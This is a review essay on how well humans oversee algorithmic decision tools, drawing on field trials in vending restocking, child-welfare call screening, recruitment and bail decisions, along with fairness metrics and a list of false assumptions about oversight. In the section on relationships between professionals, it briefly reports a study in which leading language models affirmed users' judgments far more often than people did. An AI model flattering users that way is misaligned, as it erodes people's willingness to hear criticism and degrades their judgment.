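People who have the power to override an AI system may not use it well. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, tested how much of this power to give workers. They ran a randomised field experiment with 553 workers at a Chinese company that manages more than 59,000 smart vending machines, where an AI system decides how much of each product to restock. One group could not change the system's decisions, a second could change them freely, and a third could make at most two reductions per machine.

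Unlimited overrides cut stock by 1.95% but also cut sales by 1.19%, so workers were holding back some products that customers would have bought. With the limit, stock fell by 1.28%, about two-thirds as much, and sales did not fall. Workers with a limit chose better products to override, presumably because they had to save their overrides for the cases they felt surest about. The gains were largest among experienced workers.

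This is strong evidence for a rule that is easy to apply, but the task was tame. The company wants to sell more while storing less, and it soon finds out what sold. If a limit stops a worker from correcting a third mistake, the company loses a few sales, whereas if a child protection agency allowed only two overrides per shift, the third family with a wrong score would be harmed. Allegheny's requirement for a supervisor's approval is less strict, since it makes some overrides harder but still possible.

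Staff in public agencies may already ration their overrides. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) modelled a caseworker who places homeless households and can make only a limited number of exceptions to a standard rule. Suppose the caseworker has two cases left and one exception. If exceptions help in half of all cases, by an average of 10 points when they do, saving the exception for the second case is worth 5 points on average. The caseworker should therefore use it on the first case only if the benefit is at least 5 points. It is better to save exceptions when a few bring very large benefits and most bring little, and to use them early when the benefits are all similar.

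Records from homelessness services in St. Louis, Missouri, are partly consistent with this. When places in one type of housing had just become free, caseworkers made more exceptions to the standard rule to put households there. They also made more exceptions on Mondays and early in the financial year. Staffing and intake schedules could explain the timing, and the researchers had to infer the standard rule from past placements. But if the pattern is real, a household's chance of an exception depends partly on when it applies.

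Some philosophers would remove people's power to override an AI. In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues that people mistake hard cases for easy ones, and so ignore an AI's advice when they need it most. He recommends that decision makers who recognise this weakness commit in advance to following the AI. The argument is strongest where the AI is known to be better at the hard cases and its inputs are reliable, which they were not in Allegheny County.

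### Access to the relevant facts

Some time after introducing its screening tool, Allegheny County discovered that some queries of families' records wrongly returned zero, so a family with a long history could appear to have little or none. Some of the scores screeners saw were therefore wrong, though usually not by much. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with those shown on the screen. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those the county had to investigate by law.

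Screeners' decisions matched the correct scores better than they matched the displayed ones. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. They investigated 66% of all cases that were labelled mandatory on the screen, but only 57% of those that were labelled mandatory because of the fault. Their decisions followed the correct scores less clearly when the displayed score was too high but below the top range.

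The screeners could use two kinds of information that the faulty calculation lacked: what the caller had said, and the family's correct records in the county's data system. They had learned to read those records before the tool existed. The tool displayed a score without an explanation or a list of inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that listing the inputs might have helped staff notice the fault, but might also have discouraged them from checking the original records.

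Screeners may never have realised that anything was wrong with the scores. They could have formed a view from the call and the files, and given the score little weight when it didn't match that view. That would still be effective oversight, but it depends on skills that staff hired after the tool was introduced may not have.

The study also measures success mostly by agreement with the corrected score, which is itself a prediction. Another result suggests that the screeners were right about more than the score. Where the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but too low, more than half of the investigated cases led the agency to provide services, compared with 15% of the others. But the decision to provide services is the agency's own judgement, and this outcome is missing for every family that nobody visited.

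*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial that avoids both problems. It took place in a large Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. The teams could look up a risk score much like Allegheny's, but only for a randomly chosen group of families. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months, and the researchers then linked the children to hospital records, which do not depend on the agency's decisions.

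Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer later hospital admissions for injuries, although this estimate was just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment improved by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Most of the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where the team expressed uncertainty in its notes.

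The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or investigating high-scoring children more often. They seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. The model used past records but no information about the current allegation, which the teams discussed in detail. When they had the score, they more often noted siblings, custody and how the present situation compared with the past. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved staff the effort of piecing together a family's history, which left them more attention for what was new.

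The trial shows augmentation, but the evidence for synergy is weaker because the law barred the county from letting the algorithm decide alone. The researchers instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, teams with the score appeared to do somewhat better than the algorithm alone, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial belongs to a research programme co-led by Rhema Vaithianathan, who developed both this tool and Allegheny's, though the researchers registered their plans in advance.

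Extra information helps only people who can tell which parts matter. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, describes a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, in which some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. The researchers collected facts from case reports, such as whether a defendant was homeless and what a pretrial officer had recommended, and added them to a statistical model. The model became better at predicting the successful judges' decisions and worse at predicting the other judges' decisions. The successful judges may therefore have been better at picking out useful facts, but the sample is small.

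### Attention and time

Sterz and colleagues' condition of self-control depends on the job as well as on willpower. If a job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, the person lacks self-control in this sense, however conscientious they are. The Parliament Magazine describes an extreme case from 2018, when a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in the United States. The car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision.

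A child protection team has more time than that, but not always enough. The Colorado county separates taking a call from deciding how to respond, so the team meets without a caller on the line. About a quarter of its discussions lasted 15 minutes or more, and the score's benefits were concentrated in these. Long discussions usually concern difficult families, so this doesn't prove that the extra time caused the benefits. But a team that had to decide in two minutes could hardly have compared the allegation with years of history.

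The content of the job matters too. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), based on workshops with participants who helped to design oversight work, recommends tasks that are stimulating, leave people some autonomy and let them build mastery. Sterz and colleagues add that people in badly designed jobs may override AI outputs just to feel needed. An organisation could therefore mistake frequent overrides for a sign that its staff are paying attention.

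### Wanting the right thing

Fitting intentions are easy to describe when everyone agrees on the goal. For example, a radiologist should want to find the tumour. But an organisation can still give people reasons to want something else. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent out debt notices. According to the EDPS, many employees who were supposed to check the notices processed them without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume.

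Conflicting roles can have the same effect. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must both hire the best candidates and correct unfairness in a hiring algorithm. If correcting the unfairness means interviewing people who look weaker on paper, the manager will be tempted not to.

On a wicked problem, people also disagree about which intentions fit the role. One screener may mainly want to avoid missing a child in danger, while another may mainly want to spare poor families an unnecessary investigation. Both are trying to reduce a serious risk. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a similar difficulty in Virginia, where a risk tool would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it. Judges often departed from its recommendations, which reduced some of both its potential harms and its potential benefits. Whether this was good oversight depends on the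 purpose of sentencing young people.

Sterz and colleagues leave "fitting" vague so that it can apply to many jobs. An agency has to be more specific and tell staff which risks to weigh and which objections they may act on, even if people outside the agency continue to dispute those choices. Otherwise, staff would each apply their own priorities, and a family's treatment would depend on who was on duty.

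### How well do the usual remedies work?

Researchers have tested most of the usual remedies more thoroughly in laboratories than in workplaces. The vending study is unusual because it randomly varied one rule among people doing their normal jobs. The Colorado trial also took place at work, but it tested a whole arrangement, so it cannot show which parts mattered.

**Explanations** do not reliably help people catch an AI's mistakes. In an experiment described by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When the AI's recommendation was wrong, a simple, easily understood explanation made their choices less accurate. In another experiment, reported by The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to ignore bad advice even after several rounds with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. But the EDPS also cites research in which explanations reduced overreliance,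 particularly when the task was hard and the explanation easy to follow. Staff in Allegheny and Colorado managed without explanations of individual scores, though they knew roughly what went into the scores.

**Confidence displays** made no significant difference on average in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. The EDPS still recommends them, but Sterz and colleagues describe the results as inconsistent. The displays also can't warn people about a problem the model can't detect. In Allegheny, the model could not have distinguished a false zero from any other zero.

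**Deciding before seeing the advice** improved judgments in Agudo and colleagues' experiments but not in Schlicker and colleagues' test with physicians. Sterz and colleagues cite other research which found that making people think about a case first partly counters anchoring, but that they like the system less. The Colorado teams used a mild version. Someone read the whole allegation aloud before anyone looked up the score, but team members didn't have to commit to an answer first. Nobody tested this step separately.

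**Sending only uncertain cases to people** would save them from checking hundreds of routine ones. In one method, the system produces a shortlist of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the shortlist has only one answer, the system decides by itself. Otherwise, a person picks from the list. Sterz and colleagues cite experiments in which people working from such shortlists were more accurate on certain tasks. But nobody checks the case when the only answer on the shortlist is wrong. The EDPS warns that systems often fail to detect situations they can't handle. A fault like Allegheny's could easily go unnoticed. An agency that uses this method should also send people a random sample of the cases the system decides by itself.

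**Training** seems to work better when it includes the system's failures. The EDPS cites research on industrial process control in which people who had experienced such failures in training later showed less automation bias. However, Green's review found that the bias can persist after training. Before the Colorado trial, staff worked through examples in which they should not rely on the score. One involved a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law required them to investigate. Another involved a child with a long history and a high score, but an allegation that did not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. Staff learned from these examples what the score left out, which is more specific than a general warning.

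**Planted test errors** are already used in security screening. Software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. This gives people the errors and feedback that a reliable system rarely provides. The EDPS recommends the method because it keeps people alert, but does not cite a measured drop in missed threats. A benefits office could adapt it by planting a claim matched to the wrong person's employment record, provided it removed the claim before any letter went out. It could not use the method for questions on which its own staff reasonably disagree, because there would be no agreed wrong answer to plant.

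**Second reviewers** can check a colleague's decision afterwards or judge the same case separately. Judging separately is more independent, but two people who start from the same score may still make the same mistake. The Colorado teams had to decide unanimously. Grimon and Mills could not tell whether larger teams prevented more harm. Team size also varied for reasons other than chance, so the trial provides little evidence on how many reviewers are enough.

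**Logs of overrides** are useful only if they record more than a total. An audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendation 95% of the time. As with RisCanvi, the figure alone doesn't show whether officers question the tool. To find out, an agency needs to record the reasons for decisions and what happened afterwards, and to review a sample of the cases where staff agreed with the tool. Requiring the same short note for accepting and rejecting a recommendation would keep overrides from taking more work than agreement.

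### What the organisation has to provide

An individual overseer can do little about most of these conditions. In the Polish job centres, advisers had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to change a category, and their managers banned overrides. A better display would not have changed the workloads or the ban.

Staff also need protection when they disagree with the system. Someone who wrongly rejects a recommendation has to defend a personal decision, while someone who follows a wrong one can say that they trusted the system. The EDPS argues that people can exercise judgment only if they don't fear open or hidden consequences for overriding. It also recommends that organisations examine the alerts, procedures and workload behind a failure before they blame the employee. An agency can do this by judging an override on what the employee knew at the time, and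 by holding uncritical acceptance to the same standard.

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends on relationships between people. She discusses the relationships that professionals who use an AI system have with each other, with its developers, and with the people their decisions affect.

Banks worries that AI will make professionals learn less from one another. A precise score or fluent text can make a colleague's opinion seem unnecessary. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgments 49% more often than people did. Someone who gets used to such affirmation may also become less willing to hear criticism. The Colorado teams avoided this problem because they discussed the score as a group and had to reach agreement. However, Banks's article is a theoretical argument, and the Colorado trial did not compare teams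 with individuals.

Relations between screeners and developers matter because they notice different things. A screener may see that the scores for certain families make no sense but be unable to find the cause, and a developer who can find the faulty query may not know anything is wrong until someone reports it. So the agency needs a simple way for staff to report suspicious scores, and someone with the time to look into them. The people affected can also spot errors that neither group would see, such as a debt based on someone else's wages. The EDPS recommends giving them feedback channels and a clear way to appeal.

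The Polish and Australian cases suggest adding the relationship with managers to Banks's three relationships. Managers decide how many cases each person handles, which targets count and whether an override harms someone's career. Helpful developers and colleagues can't make up for pressure from a manager to clear cases quickly.

### Twelve false assumptions

The EDPS lists twelve assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of human oversight. Two concern the technology, seven concern how people and machines work together, and three concern the people themselves.

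| False assumption | Why it can fail |
|---|---|
| **Technology** | |
| The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected. | Real settings include cases that were rare or absent in the training data. |
| It will hand over to a person in unusual situations. | It may not recognise them, or may have no way to hand over. |
| **People and machines together** | |
| Automation does not influence human judgment. | A recommendation affects which options people consider. |
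| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it. | Someone who accepts every output adds nothing to it. |
| Operators have the authority to decide. | They may fear the consequences or feel unqualified to disagree. |
| People and machines work better together. | Each can add to the other's weaknesses. |
| Operators have the means to override the system. | Controls and information may be inadequate or arrive too late. |
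| Transparency and explanations improve oversight. | A plausible explanation can hide a flaw. |
| Oversight can make up for a poor system. | Flaws are often subtle, and relying on people can delay repairs. |
| **People** | |
| Operators know what to do. | Many have no clear instructions on when to intervene. |
| They are able to do it. | They may be distracted, overloaded or out of practice. |
| They have fitting intentions. | Targets and loyalty to the employer can pull them another way. |

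The EDPS illustrates the list with well-known failures, so its examples show what can go wrong but not how often. Some of the assumptions are also true in some places. In Colorado, for example, people and an algorithm worked better together than people did alone. The mistake is to accept any of the assumptions without checking.

### Testing the overseers

Organisations test AI systems before using them but seldom test whether their staff can catch the systems' mistakes. Green has called for agencies to produce evidence that oversight works before they rely on it. While the EU's AI Act was still a draft, The Parliament Magazine published a more specific proposal to include randomised trials of human oversight in the checks that high-risk systems must pass. If people could not prevent a system's biases, nobody would be allowed to use it in that form. The EDPS has since called for standard measures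 of how well overseers perform.

Without such evidence, oversight may only reassure the public, as Green warned. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article by oversight researchers, recommends that organisations first decide what the overseer is for, such as catching errors, explaining decisions or giving people a way to challenge them. A test designed for one purpose may reveal nothing about the others.

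A child protection agency could run two kinds of test. Before introducing a tool, it could give staff realistic but fictional cases, some with scores based on missing or mismatched records, and count how many of these faulty scores they corrected and how many sound scores they rejected. The cases would have to be fictional because, as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, deliberately showing staff wrong scores for real children would be unethical. Once staff had passed, the agency could make the tool available for a random selection of families, as in Colorado, and compare them with the other families on outcomes the agency does not control.

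Trials take time and money, and small agencies may have too few cases to learn much from a trial. Even Colorado's trial, which included thousands of children, could not detect changes in rare outcomes such as removal. Agencies would also need to repeat the fictional cases when the model changed or experienced staff left. Sharing a common set of cases would reduce the cost and let agencies compare results.

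When people disagree about a tool's purpose, neither test can determine whether staff correct it in the right direction. The agency can still test whether staff recognise that a recommendation depends on a disputed priority, and whether anyone with authority responds when they point this out.

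## Does adding a person make decisions fairer?

Organisations that have a person review an AI system's recommendations often expect the person to correct unfairness as well as mistakes. Whether people do so varies by setting. Hotline screeners in Pennsylvania investigated Black and white children at more similar rates than following their algorithm alone would have produced. People choosing job applicants in an online experiment mostly copied the bias of the AI advising them. In one study, judges treated Black and white defendants less equally after receiving risk scores than before. Separating three meanings of fairness makes these results easier to compare.

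### Three meanings of fairness

Fairness can mean treating groups equally. For example, a hotline might investigate the same share of Black and white families, or make wrongful investigations equally rare in both groups. Nobody can check this from a single file, because it depends on totals.

Fairness can also mean attention to the individual case. A mother who went to prison ten years ago may have little in common with most parents who have a prison record. If an agency treats her as an average member of that category, she has grounds for complaint even if the agency's errors fall equally on every group.

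People also want a fair procedure, whatever the outcome. They want the decision maker to apply the same rules to everyone, to have no personal stake in the result, to give reasons and to listen to a reply.

Paying attention to each individual case can conflict with applying the same procedure to everyone. A screener might listen carefully to one family and make an exception for them. But if the screener listens longer to families who resemble their own, the exceptions will favour one group. Banning exceptions would make the procedure uniform, but the agency would then ignore whatever makes a case unusual.

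Daish, Roach and Dix, in *Enhancing Fairness, Justice and Accuracy of Hybrid Human-AI Decisions*, distinguish justice, which they define as following the rules, from fairness, which is how someone morally judges those rules. A judge may impose a lawful penalty that the judge thinks is fair and the defendant thinks is unfair. They argue that developers can't settle what is fair by building a formula into an AI system, because views of fairness differ between people and change with experience. They would leave that judgment to people and use statistics to alert them to possible injustices. Their position paper does not test how well people would do this.

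### Why measures of group fairness conflict

There are several ways to measure whether a tool treats groups equally, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same tool. Suppose an agency uses a tool to flag people for investigation in two groups of 100. Group A contains 50 true cases (people the agency would be right to investigate), and group B contains 20.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
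| True cases | 50 | 20 |
| True cases the tool flags | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Other people the tool flags | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are right | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Share of other people who get a wrongful flag | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The tool flags the same share of true cases in both groups, and its flags are equally likely to be correct. But someone who has done nothing wrong is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

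This follows from the numbers of true cases. Let *p* be the share of a group who are true cases, *s* the share of true cases that the tool finds, and *v* the share of its flags that are right. Then:

wrongful flag rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *s*

In the example, *s* and *v* are 0.8 in both groups, so the last two terms multiply to 0.2. The first term is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, which gives 20% and 5%.

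Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that if true cases are more common in one group, an imperfect tool cannot equalise all three of these measures across both groups: the share of its flags that are correct, the share of true cases it finds, and the share of non-cases it wrongly flags. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores. Both conflicts disappear only if true cases are equally common in the groups or prediction is perfect.

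Removing one inequality therefore creates another. The agency could raise group B's wrongful flag rate to 20% by flagging 12 more innocent people, but half of group B's flags would then be wrong, and nobody in group A would be better off. It could lower group A's rate by demanding stronger evidence for that group, but it would then usually miss more of group A's true cases. If it flagged 50 people in each group, at least 30 of group B's flags would be wrong, because group B has only 20 true cases. Daish and colleagues point out that someone has to choose one definition of fairness or find a compromise. Amsterdam faced this choice when it tried to build a fair tool for detecting welfare fraud.

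Giving a person the final decision does not avoid the conflict, because the formula holds for any yes-or-no decisions, whoever makes them. But a person with better information can reduce it. Suppose a screener's phone calls clear eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in group A and three of the four in group B, without clearing any true cases. The wrongful flag rates fall to 4% and about 1%, and the remaining flags are right about 95% of the time in both groups. A person who merely accepts more cases from one group and fewer from the other redistributes the errors.

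The example also assumes that everyone agrees on who the true cases are. People may disagree about this on a wicked problem, and the recorded difference between 50 and 20 may partly reflect where the agency has looked in the past.

### Professionals who knew the AI was biased

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would resist a discriminatory AI. The researchers, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 people working in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

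The researchers first had members of the public act as applicants. Each applicant solved as many addition problems as possible in five minutes, then decided how much of a loan to repay after it had tripled in value. The researchers used the results to train two AIs. A "generic" AI predicted performance from gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. A "fair" AI left out gender and nationality, which reduced its measured accuracy from about 92% to 85%.

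Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, and earned more if the chosen applicants did well. Some decided alone, some had advice from the fair AI and some from the generic one, which strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals who had advice which AI it came from, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

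The warning does not seem to have helped, because the professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. The fair AI did not reduce bias based on nationality.

The professionals followed both kinds of AI only weakly, so automation bias is not the obvious explanation. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. But a small, consistent influence adds up over thousands of decisions, so a biased AI can change who gets hired even if the people using it ignore most of its advice.

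The professionals also had their own biases. The researchers measured them by asking each person in advance what kind of applicant they preferred. These preferences affected choices about as strongly with either AI as without one. People may still have overridden the fair AI partly to suit their preferences, as Gaudeul and colleagues conclude.

The fair AI was fair only in that it ignored two characteristics. Ignoring a characteristic is not always enough to make decisions fair. For example, an algorithm used by hospitals predicted health spending without using race and still underestimated Black patients' needs.

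### When candidates are equally qualified

People followed an AI much more closely in an experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, 528 people in the United States shortlisted candidates for 16 kinds of job, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. They had four minutes to choose three of five men. Two were White, two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The candidates' names and the student and community groups they belonged to indicated their race. Other people had already rated the work histories of the four qualified candidates as about equally good.

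Each participant made one shortlist without AI and three with recommendations from a simulated AI, whose bias the researchers varied. They set the moderate level of bias to match tests in which three real language models ranked résumés. The table shows the results for high-status jobs. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose one or two White candidates, so an unbiased group of participants should produce mostly White shortlists about half the time.

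| AI's bias | Recommendations favouring White candidates | Shortlists that were mostly White |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% |
| None | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate, for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe, for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate, against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe, against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the AI's moderate bias almost exactly and resisted severe bias only slightly. They followed the AI whether or not its preference matched common stereotypes. Even people who later rated the advice as poor often followed it. For high-status jobs, severe bias against White candidates made these people about 45 percentage points less likely to choose a mostly White shortlist.

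Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing, a sorting task that measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Employers use similar tests in bias training. These participants seemed about 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

The online volunteers copied the AI closely, whereas the European professionals mostly ignored it. One likely reason is that the volunteers' four qualified candidates were about equally good, so they lost nothing by using the AI to break the tie. The European applicants differed in education, income and interview score, which gave the professionals their own reasons to choose. Wilson and colleagues also didn't tell the volunteers that the AI might be biased. Their result probably applies best to hurried shortlisting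 from many similar applications, which is common in recruitment. In such shortlisting, each choice looks defensible and the bias is visible only in the totals.

### Recruiters, AI and both together

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both*, compared all three arrangements on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about vacancies. Since 2023, the platform has first shown them a list of 100 candidates recommended by AI, and they can use or skip the list. The platform hides candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters.

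The researchers analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. They calculated the ratio of women's chance of being contacted to men's, where 1 means equal chances and a lower number means women were less likely to hear about a job. To assess the AI alone, they worked out what would have happened if the platform had automatically contacted its top recommendations.

| | Women's chance of contact relative to men's |
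|---|---|
| AI alone (hypothetical) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the AI's list | 0.854 |

Results were most equal when recruiters used the list and then ran their own searches. The ratio was 0.876 among candidates they found in those searches, compared with 0.791 among candidates they took from the list. Closer attention was also associated with more equal results. Among recruiters who skipped the list, the ratio was 0.687 for candidates they only saw in search results and 0.813 for those they decided to contact.

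This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that using the AI made recruiters fairer, because recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on a vacancy's industry and how difficult they thought it was. The ratio for the AI's own recommendations was 0.710 for vacancies where recruiters used the list and 0.699 for all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.68 where they didn't use it. So the vacancies where recruiters used the AI already favoured women slightly more, which could account for much of the difference between 0.813 and 0.854. The paper's text gives that difference as 0.063, but its table of averages gives 0.041.

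The comparison with the AI alone is stronger, because the recruiters' ratio was more than 0.11 higher even when they worked without the AI. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the AI may have learned from data from a period when recruiters could still see names and photos. If so, people introduced the bias that later recruiters partly removed.

The benchmark is also debatable. The ratio compares everyone with a CV online, whether or not they are qualified for a particular vacancy. If an employer needs electricians and most electricians are men, recruiters will contact more men without treating any woman unfairly. But the mix of occupations doesn't explain the whole gap, because men also had better chances than women within most occupations. Among people whose CVs were classified under electrical work, for example, the ratio was 0.59.

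### Black and white families in Allegheny County

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the Allegheny screeners' actual decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child whom the county's tool scored 15 or more out of 20. The county later supplied corrected data, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reported the following recalculated results for calls the county did not have to investigate.

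| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Decisions by screeners using the tool showed less than half the racial gap of the tool alone, but almost the same gap as screeners' decisions before the tool was introduced. The screeners probably stopped the tool from widening the gap, mainly by continuing to decide much as they had before.

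The size of the improvement depends on the hypothetical policy. With a cut-off of 15, the county would have investigated 58% of children, considerably more than the screeners did. If it had investigated only children whose scores were high enough for the "mandatory" label, it would have investigated about 26% of all children and the gap would have been 11.7 points. That is still larger than the screeners' gap, so the finding doesn't depend on an unusually unfavourable cut-off.

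To learn how screeners did this, Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine of them and four supervisors. The staff considered all the information about a family together and allowed for what they saw as the tool's limitations. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a GroupLens blog post by one of the study's co-authors, gives an example. One worker looked at criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs, and explained that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The post adds that workers reduced the disparities whether or not they intended to. Paying attention to individual cases made the treatment of groups more equal, presumably because old records of this kind raised Black families' scores more often.

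A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer. If Black children in the county were in greater danger, equal rates of investigation would leave more of them unprotected. An investigation can also burden a family or lead it to useful services. Accuracy might help settle whether the gap was justified, but the accuracy results reversed when the data were corrected. The tool alone was more accurate than screeners using it in the original data (51.0% to 46.5%) but less accurate in the corrected data (48.4% to 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not say which was better. They also argued that screeners were not trying to predict removals and repeat calls, the tool's targets, so judging them by those targets was like scoring players at a game they are not playing.

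According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, an evaluation commissioned by the county found that racial gaps in investigation rates narrowed after the tool arrived, while gaps in accuracy may have widened. The tool's effect on fairness can therefore look better or worse depending on the measure, and its supporters and critics could each cite part of the result.

The results are also consistent with the argument in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) that the tool made decisions more complicated and left call screeners to reduce its bias. If the tool adds a disparity that staff then have to remove, its benefits must be in something other than fairness, and the county depends on staff to keep removing the disparity.

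### The Colorado trial

Grimon and Mills's randomised trial gives better evidence on cause and effect, and suggests that the score and the staff corrected different biases in each other.

When teams couldn't see the algorithm's score, they were far more likely to investigate Black children than other children, even among those the algorithm rated low-risk. In the lower-scoring half of the sample, the difference was 60 percentage points. When teams could see the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children. The researchers suggest that the score prompted staff to compare these children with other low-risk children, and so to rely less on stereotypes.

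To see what the algorithm would have done alone, the researchers simulated a rule of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. Under this rule, more Hispanic and low-income children would have been investigated than when staff decided without the score, with no sign that these children would have been better protected than when staff had the score. Staff with the score had a smaller gap between groups than the simulated rule in every comparison by race, ethnicity, gender and income, though some of the differences were uncertain.

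The trial also measured children's safety, which matters more to them than how often the agency investigated their group. When teams worked without the score, Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment than other children. Black children seemed to as well, but there were too few to be sure. The estimated gaps were 50% to 80% smaller when teams had the score.

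These estimates are weak evidence. Only about 170 of the 4,681 children were Black, and some of the groups behind the 60-point figure may have had as few as 23 children. The reductions in health gaps could be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result for them, but the researchers later traced it to their misuse of a statistical command. They found no increase in harm among the low-scoring Black children whom teams investigated less often, but the trial was too small to rule one out.

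### Judges with risk scores

Research on bail suggests that adding a person can make decisions less fair. When a judge sets bail, a defendant who can't pay stays in jail until trial. Cheng and colleagues describe a study by Albright of judges who received a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant. The judges required bail from Black defendants more often than from white defendants, and the gap was larger than it had been before they received the scores. The gap would have been smaller if they had followed every recommendation. Albright suggests that the judges disagreed with the algorithm more for some types of defendant than for others.

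Judges using a tool can make less equal decisions than either the judges or the tool would alone. Suppose judges used to require bail from 40 of 100 Black defendants and 40 of 100 white defendants. A new tool recommends it for only 20 in each group. The judges accept all of the tool's more lenient recommendations for white defendants but only half of those for Black defendants. They now require bail from 30 Black defendants and 20 white ones. Both groups are better off than before, but there is now a gap of ten between them.

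The real numbers and reasons were no doubt less tidy. Some judges may have had information that justified departing from a recommendation, and we can't tell from investigation rates or bail rates whether any particular decision was wrong. Still, staff in both places could reject an algorithm's advice, and the way they used that discretion narrowed a racial gap in Allegheny County but widened one in the courts.

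### Does a person make the procedure fairer?

All these studies compare outcomes, but someone who loses a job or faces an investigation may care just as much about how the decision was made. The research that Kaya and Bogers review is mixed on whether people consider human decisions fairer than AI ones. In one study, employees considered AI evaluations of their performance fairer and more accurate than the average manager's. In hiring, one study found that people thought AI decisions fairer than human ones, while another found that applicants thought AI screening less fair.

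These studies measure perceptions, and a procedure can seem fair without being fair. A friendly official who explains a decision but has no power to change it may leave people satisfied without giving them a real hearing. Conversely, an applicant may distrust an official who follows the rules carefully. To make a procedure fairer, a reviewer must at least be able to hear the person's side and act on it. The reviewers in the hiring experiments couldn't speak to the applicants. A screener can question the caller, but a family whose case the agency doesn't investigate may never learn that anyone reported it.

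### When people remove bias and when they add it

The effect of adding a person seems to depend on who uses discretion, for whom they use it and what they know.

Decision makers' aims determine which recommendations they think are worth rejecting. Allegheny's screeners wanted to know whether a child was safe now, which gave them a reason to discount an old record. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the European professionals, Gaudeul and colleagues found that they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. EU Policy Lab's summary of the research, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), says that professionals often put the company's interests before fairness. Someone with that attitude is unlikely to correct a bias that the company benefits from or has not noticed.

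Choosing fair-minded people may help less than changing their working arrangements. At Jobindex, differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in how equally they contacted men and women. The recruiters shared a search system, a database and instructions on how many people to contact. In Colorado, some racial and social gaps narrowed more when larger teams used the score, though team size was not randomly assigned.

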